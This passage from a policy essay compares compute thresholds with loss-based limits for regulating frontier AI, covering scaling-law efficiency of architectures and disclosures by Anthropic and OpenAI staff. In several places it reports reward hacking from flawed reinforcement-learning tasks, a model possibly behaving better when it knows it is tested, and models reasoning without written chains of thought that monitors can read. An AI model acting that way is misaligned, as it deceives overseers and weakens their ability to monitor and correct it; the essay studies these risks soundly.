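
$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = K\,\ell^{-(1/\alpha_{\text{old}} - 1/\alpha_{\text{new}})}$$

where $K$ is a constant. With equal exponents, $\ell$ drops out and the saving is the same at every scale. The two LSTM figures imply that the difference between $1/\alpha_{\text{old}}$ and $1/\alpha_{\text{new}}$ is about 4.2, so each further 10% reduction in avoidable loss would increase the Transformer's advantage by more than half.

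That can't continue indefinitely, and the fits start at $10^{16}$ FLOP, a ten-billionth of the American thresholds. But the result suggests that a design that saves little compute in a small experiment could save much more in a large run. The saving projected for Olmo Hybrid also grows with scale. If the 1.9-fold saving in training tokens at 70 billion parameters also held for compute at the threshold, a hybrid could match a $10^{26}$-FLOP Transformer with about $5.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

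When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an older version, the compute saving seemed constant across scales, as did the saving from a better optimizer. A fixed correction may therefore be enough for refinements of a familiar design. It is riskier for a change in how the model stores earlier text, such as the change from an LSTM to a Transformer.

Architecture is also only part of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Transformer was equivalent to a sevenfold increase in compute, while all algorithmic improvements over nine years were equivalent to an increase of about 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for about a fifth of that progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much larger advantage over the LSTM, about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. An estimate that averages over models of many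 sizes could miss a gain that grows with scale.

A 20,000-fold gain over nine years averages roughly threefold a year. The hypothetical design that reaches the old loss at $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would therefore require only about a year of progress at that rate. A fixed threshold would become outdated even if every developer kept using Transformers, because better data and training methods also save compute.

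### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training.

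Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement, which is qualified by "most", is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. If so, California's definition would cover those models but miss others close behind them.

Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心's account of his article, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP for any single training run, even with no limits on its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A developer's total compute could therefore remain informative after the compute used for any one model no longer is.

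backslashN worries about the consequences for international agreements. Some proposals would monitor large computing clusters and leave small ones alone, on the assumption that small clusters will not be able to train dangerous models for some time. The more efficient training becomes, the less time that assumption allows.

McCandlish's statement is strong evidence that $10^{26}$ FLOP no longer separates frontier models from the rest, but weak evidence about architecture, because Anthropic has not disclosed its models' designs or how much each improvement contributed. Better data and training methods could explain the result without any change in architecture.

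McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. An incident can fall outside a law for reasons other than the threshold, such as a narrow definition of what developers must report, so these cases alone don't show how much a lower threshold would help.

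Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. But if training efficiency triples each year, a tenfold reduction offsets only about two years of progress. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capabilities, and each reduction would bring more developers under regulation.

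### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defense of compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure. They argue that it should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits the first step because it is a single number, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it, for example against records of hardware use.

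Heim and Koessler also say that regulators should update thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology changes. The European law is fairly close to this approach, since exceeding the threshold leads to evaluation and the Commission can add or exempt individual models.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is more skeptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A new architecture could make an existing threshold obsolete by changing the relationship between compute and performance.

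One of Hooker's examples is that Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, from 2023. Estimated with $6ND$ and the published token counts, training took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for Llama 3 8B and about $4 \times 10^{24}$ for Falcon, so the better model used less than a fifth as much compute. The example is good evidence that ranking models by compute can give the wrong order, but both models are Transformers, so a new kind of architecture doesn't explain the result.

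Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the models being released, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. A moving threshold would help if the whole industry adopted a more efficient design, because typical training compute would then fall and the threshold could fall with it. It would help less if one company kept a better design secret, because that company's models would not stand out by their training compute.

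Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* takes a position between the two. It describes compute as an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, partly because some uses of compute contribute more to capability than others and tools such as web search add abilities after training. But it finds that compute has advantages many alternatives lack. Its suggestions include reviewing compute measures periodically, adding a broader program of evaluations, and regulating organizations or uses of AI instead of individual models.

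If a threshold used as a first filter covers a harmless model, later evaluations can show that the model is harmless, and the developer loses only some time and money. The filter handles the opposite error poorly, because an efficient model that stays below the threshold never reaches those evaluations. McCandlish's disclosure and the argument from architecture both concern this second error.

The Commission has the power to designate smaller models, so it could cover some of them if it learns about them in time. Rules could also apply to a developer as a whole. For example, a company that spends heavily on AI research could have to evaluate all its strongest models, regardless of their design or how much compute each one took.

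### Common limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to use loss both to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal as industry-wide. In Kaplan's summary, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

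A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it automatically adjusts for efficiency. If a new architecture reaches the limit with a third of the compute, its developer has to stop there. Regulators don't need to know whether the efficiency gain came from architecture, data or an optimizer, or whether it grows with scale. Loss can also serve as an early warning, since developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and predict it fairly accurately before a large training run.

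Ajeya Cotra of METR calls loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI development. Another METR staff member, writing personally as Tenobrus, is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, considers loss highly useful but says it misses at least half the picture because it describes only pretraining.

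According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute now reflects a model's capability much less well than loss does. He disagrees with Pachocki about using loss as the sole basis for a limit, but accepts that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan first objects that loss can't measure gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scores higher on Anthropic's capability index. This objection would apply even if every company used the same architecture.

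Ivanov roughly estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the trend among open-weight models also held at the frontier. Ivanov is not sure that it would hold, especially if companies could improve their models only through post-training and longer reasoning. They would then have more reason to invest in both, so progress could be faster than the past trend suggests.

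The second objection is that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer close to the limit would benefit from a higher measured loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks ordinary choices about training and measurement could raise it without making the finished model less useful. The company would lose almost nothing, because customers do not pay for a low loss. It is harder to make a finished model score worse on capability tests without harming the product or lying about the results.

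This is a serious objection to a limit that companies enforce on themselves. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem by choosing the test text, setting the procedure and inspecting the training run. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, according to 机器之心. But evaluators would still have to judge whether an unusual design choice had a legitimate purpose, which is difficult when architectures are changing quickly.

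The third objection is that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, since they could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it much harder afterward. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, because a flaw in one of the tasks used for reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of these tasks and, according to 凤凰网科技, believes that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better ways to train models.

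Anthropic has some evidence that stronger pretrained models are easier to align. It ran automated alignment tests on four models post-trained at about the same time, and the larger models showed less misaligned behavior. 机器之心 reports scores (lower is better) of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when observed. The comparison also varies the strength of the pretrained model, and it doesn't test the choice between more pretraining and more reinforcement learning that a limit would create.

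The other side also has a safety argument. OpenAI worries that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. It has found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without a written chain of thought, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to read. Kaplan agrees that the risk exists but replies that the monitoring models can improve too. He concludes that limiting pretraining but not reinforcement learning is the greater danger.

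He would keep loss as an early warning and also track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

### How architecture affects each approach

A limit on loss solves the first of the two problems that architecture creates but not the second.

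| | Compute threshold | Limit on loss | Tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the result is available | Estimated before training | Forecast before training, measured during and after pretraining | After post-training |
| More efficient architecture | Can escape the rule | Reaches the limit with less compute | Tests measure the result directly |
| Different abilities at the same loss | Missed | Missed | Found, if the tests cover them |
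| Better post-training | Counts the compute but not the gain | Missed | Found |

The second problem matters more for some abilities than for others. Architectures with equal loss usually score within a few points of each other on short tests of knowledge and common sense, whereas post-training can make models with almost the same loss differ by more than 20 points on Anthropic's index. For general capability, Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning therefore matters more than any objection based on architecture.

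Particular abilities can vary much more. Qiao and colleagues found that removing some position signals can greatly improve a hybrid's retrieval with almost no change in loss. A company could make such a change for ordinary engineering reasons, and its model would remain about as far from the limit as before. Retrieval may matter for risk as well as usefulness. For example, an AI agent searching a large program for security flaws has to connect details that are far apart.

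Whether a safety limit based on loss is too strict or too lenient also depends on the model's architecture. A limit set using full-attention Transformers would probably be stricter than necessary for pure fixed-state models, which tend to be worse at retrieval than their loss suggests. It could be too lenient for looped models if they reason better than ordinary models with the same loss. Looping also gives a model more computation before it writes each token, which could make the monitoring problem worse at a given loss. This is a practical concern because GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer.

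A single loss limit also can't apply to companies that use different test code and scales. Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first, since the change between successive models from the same company is already informative. To set a common limit, evaluators would need to test on new, unpublished text, measure loss in bits per byte or a similar unit, and fix the amount of earlier text used for each prediction.

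A limit based on loss would still not fit some designs, such as text diffusion models. These models fill in many tokens together instead of predicting the next one, and their developers can usually calculate only an upper bound on the loss. A rule that treated this bound as an ordinary loss would make such a model seem further from the limit than it is.

These problems don't require a separate limit for every architecture. Small changes to a Transformer have so far barely changed the relationship between loss and performance on short tests, so an existing limit could still apply. If a change affects how a model stores earlier text or how much computation it performs per token, there is good reason to repeat the capability tests before relying on the old limit. Developers would have to tell evaluators about such changes, but not necessarily the public. Evaluators could also ask for the loss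 on tokens that depend on distant text, which would reveal some differences in retrieval before post-training begins.
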